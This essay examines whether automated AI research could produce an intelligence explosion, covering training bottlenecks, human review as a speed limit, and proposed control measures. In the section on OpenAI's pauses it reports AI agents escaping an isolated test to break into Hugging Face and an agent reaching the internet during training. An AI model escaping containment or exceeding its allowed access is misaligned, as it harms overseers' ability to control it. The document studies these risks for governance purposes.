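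Solomonoff's example leaves out the growing research effort behind Moore's law and the time it takes to build a chip factory. Some of the loops Ord considers take decades, such as developing a successor to the light-based process that makes the most advanced chips. Improving the main stage of training takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but that software accounts for only a small part of its research ability. The gains from rewriting it would soon run out if nothing else changed.

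Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they reach a minimum and each round still improves A by a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential again. He finds it plausible that progress would start as an exponential at human speed, become superexponential while automation shortens generation times, settle into a much faster exponential, and then level off. In that case, the superexponential models describe only the transition between the two exponentials. The second exponential could still be alarming, since a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

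### Retraining the model

Training is the most obvious step with a minimum length, and that minimum could matter soon. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Alan Chan and 21 others, including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, uses averages of Ho and Whitfill's values for λ and β to estimate that each doubling of software efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, nine would take about 17 months, and progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as today.

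The third doubling would take only 2.6 months and the ninth about 15 days, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Several doublings could happen during one training run, but until it finished, researchers could use only those that also improve existing models. The estimate assumes no such bottleneck appears. Chan and colleagues discuss slow processes separately and say there is no direct evidence on how much these processes would limit progress.

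Davidson studied the problem in a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He divides each round into improving the software and retraining the model, and asks how much better the software must get before the whole round takes half as long. With his median inputs, five doublings of software are enough to double the pace of research. Halving the training time as well takes a sixth, which lets the company train an equally capable model with half the computing. Each doubling then takes 11% less time than the last, compared with 13% without retraining, and the whole acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining causes a larger slowdown in extreme scenarios, such as when one doubling would otherwise be enough to double the pace and retraining raises that to two.

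This analysis assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also built a spreadsheet for the case where full automation arrives suddenly, with software already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025 and the first training run still long:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months to infinity without retraining | With a first run of 30 days | With a first run of 100 days |
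|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

A 100-day training run roughly triples the time because the company has already put so much computing into the first model that further training takes months to make a large difference, even with better methods. Half the computing also goes to training instead of research.

The last column may still be too optimistic. In the spreadsheet, the company keeps adding training to an existing model, so there are no separate rounds and no minimum round length, which is why the curve can reach infinity. If every new model needed even a week of training from scratch, Ord's theorem would rule out a singularity, although progress could be extremely fast.

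Eth and Davidson argued in their Forethought paper that long training runs would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. In their example, training methods become 30 times as efficient. The company uses a factor of three to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. They expect that training time could eventually approach zero if each run can be somewhat shorter than the last. Ord's condition is stricter because all the runs must fit within a finite period. Runs of 60, 30, 20 and 15 days, continuing in the same pattern, also approach zero in length, but their total length is infinite.

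The present length of a training run is partly a commercial choice. Eth and Davidson point out that a company has a strong reason to finish training sooner if it expects its model to be out of date within weeks. It could also improve existing models through better prompts, shorter fine-tuning or changes to individual parts. These methods would probably make the early rounds much shorter. But to halve the length of a run, a company must either spread the same work over more chips at once or do less of it. Davidson warns that retraining could slow progress much more if companies cannot spread the work over more chips.

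### A review that always takes a month

Most of these forecasts allow no time for people to examine a new model. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody stops to check it, and the AI Futures Project makes its dates conditional on no deliberate slowdown. Suppose instead that AI's work on each round takes six months at first and falls to one week as the systems improve, while people always spend a month reviewing the new model before it may work on its successor:

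| AI's work per round | Length of the whole round | Rounds a year without review | Rounds a year with review | Share of the round spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 months | 2 | 1.7 | 14% |
| 3 months | 4 months | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| 1 month | 2 months | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| 1 week | 1.2 months | 52 | 9.8 | 81% |
| No time at all | 1 month | No limit | 12 | 100% |

AI's part of the work becomes 26 times as fast, but the whole round becomes only 5.7 times as fast. At first, leaving human review out of the forecast would cause only a small error. By the end, review takes up most of the round, and further improvement in AI cannot raise the pace above 12 rounds a year.

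If each round includes a human review of fixed length, the generation time has a minimum, so Ord's theorem would rule out singular growth. This is an inference, since Ord does not discuss human review as part of the generation time.

Progress can still be fast without a singularity. If each round doubles A, 9.8 rounds a year improve it more than 800-fold. Growth could even remain superexponential if each round brought a larger improvement than the last, though reviewers would have the same month to understand a much larger change. The month of review also delays progress less if the older model keeps doing research during it. The new model would then receive a month's worth of improvements, instead of a week's, before its successor's training began.

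A company could get around a review of every round by making more progress in each one. Requiring a review after a set amount of progress would prevent this. If a month's pause followed every doubling of capability, capability could double at most 12 times a year however the company divided up its work, so growth could be no faster than exponential. Such a rule would need an agreed measure of capability. Ord notes that the same progress can look exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another, so the choice of scale would determine how strict the rule was.

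### Pauses and reviews at OpenAI

Recent events at OpenAI give some evidence of how long human steps take. In July 2026, its agents escaped an isolated security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming Astra model and would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

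Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested smaller ones. OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

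OpenAI's second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, an agent in training got onto the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then spent eleven days finding the cause and adding two independent barriers. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, so most of the time in such an emergency is spent deciding what has happened and fixing the cause.

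The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and other work continued during them. At METR's latest doubling time of 110 days, that is less than a quarter of a doubling of the time horizon. In Davidson and Houlden's median run, software doubles every nine to eleven days, so a complete stop of the same length would mean losing more than two doublings. The faster research goes, the more progress a company gives up by taking a week to investigate something.

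Both pauses were responses to particular dangers, so they do not set a minimum length for every round. Regular reviews come closer to doing so. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a full evidence-based argument like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, but OpenAI concedes that such an argument is hard to produce for AI because unexpected behaviour appears at each new level of capability. If developers have to rebuild the argument at each level, they will have to repeat that work however fast the research becomes.

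In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from training to release. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from isolated research to staff use and another before public release, as 日本時事新聞 reports. The first review matters more for generation time, because a model used by staff can reach the company's source code and internal systems and begin to help with ordinary research. A delay before public release costs the company revenue, but its researchers can keep using the model.

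Reviewing a model's everyday work also takes time. Code review had already become a constraint at Anthropic, and the amount of material to review is growing. Assuming a fixed month may therefore underestimate how long the company needs if people still have to read most of what AI produces.

### Speed limits and the pressure against them

Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider setting conditions for companies to continue developing or using AI that automates AI research. These could include close monitoring of the automated work, consultation with people outside the company, or a limit on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They also suggest independent evaluation before a company uses a new system internally, isolated facilities for some of the work, and the ability to pause particular jobs in a data centre. They want governments to prepare these measures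 in advance because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking.

The case for a speed limit is that some of society's responses to AI are slow. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. Ord adds that with larger jumps between models, society would have no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much stronger ones arrived. The argument is weaker for computer security, where AI can speed up defence as well as attack, although organisations may still be slow to install fixes.

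Speed limits would also delay medical treatments and other benefits, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed rule to hold back every company except its favourite.

A company that waits for review may also lose to one that doesn't. In the example above, a rival that skipped the review would complete 52 rounds a year, compared with 9.8 for the company that waited, and the incentive to skip review is greatest when AI is fastest. OpenAI has twice paused on its own, so competition does not rule out all restraint. But neither pause lasted much more than two weeks, and both came when the company had an immediate security problem. A month's delay in every round would be much harder to sustain alone. Chan and colleagues therefore want tools for verifying agreements to slow down, including international ones. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier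 AI, part II* similarly called for collective action among the leading companies, backed by governments, to pace development.

AI reviewers could remove much of the delay without any agreement. At OpenAI, software already examines the work first and passes the most serious alerts to staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. It also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon. If AI cut the one-month review to three days, a company whose AI took a week to do its part of each round could complete about 36 rounds a year instead of 9.8. If no human step remained, review would speed up along with everything else and would no longer set a minimum time for each round.

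AI reviewers use computing power, which slows progress in a different way. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run it. On a fixed set of chips, with λ at 0.6, that would make research about 10% slower at every level of A, but would not change whether progress accelerates. The time saved by using AI reviewers is worthwhile only if they are reliable. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and report that recent models have become harder to oversee.
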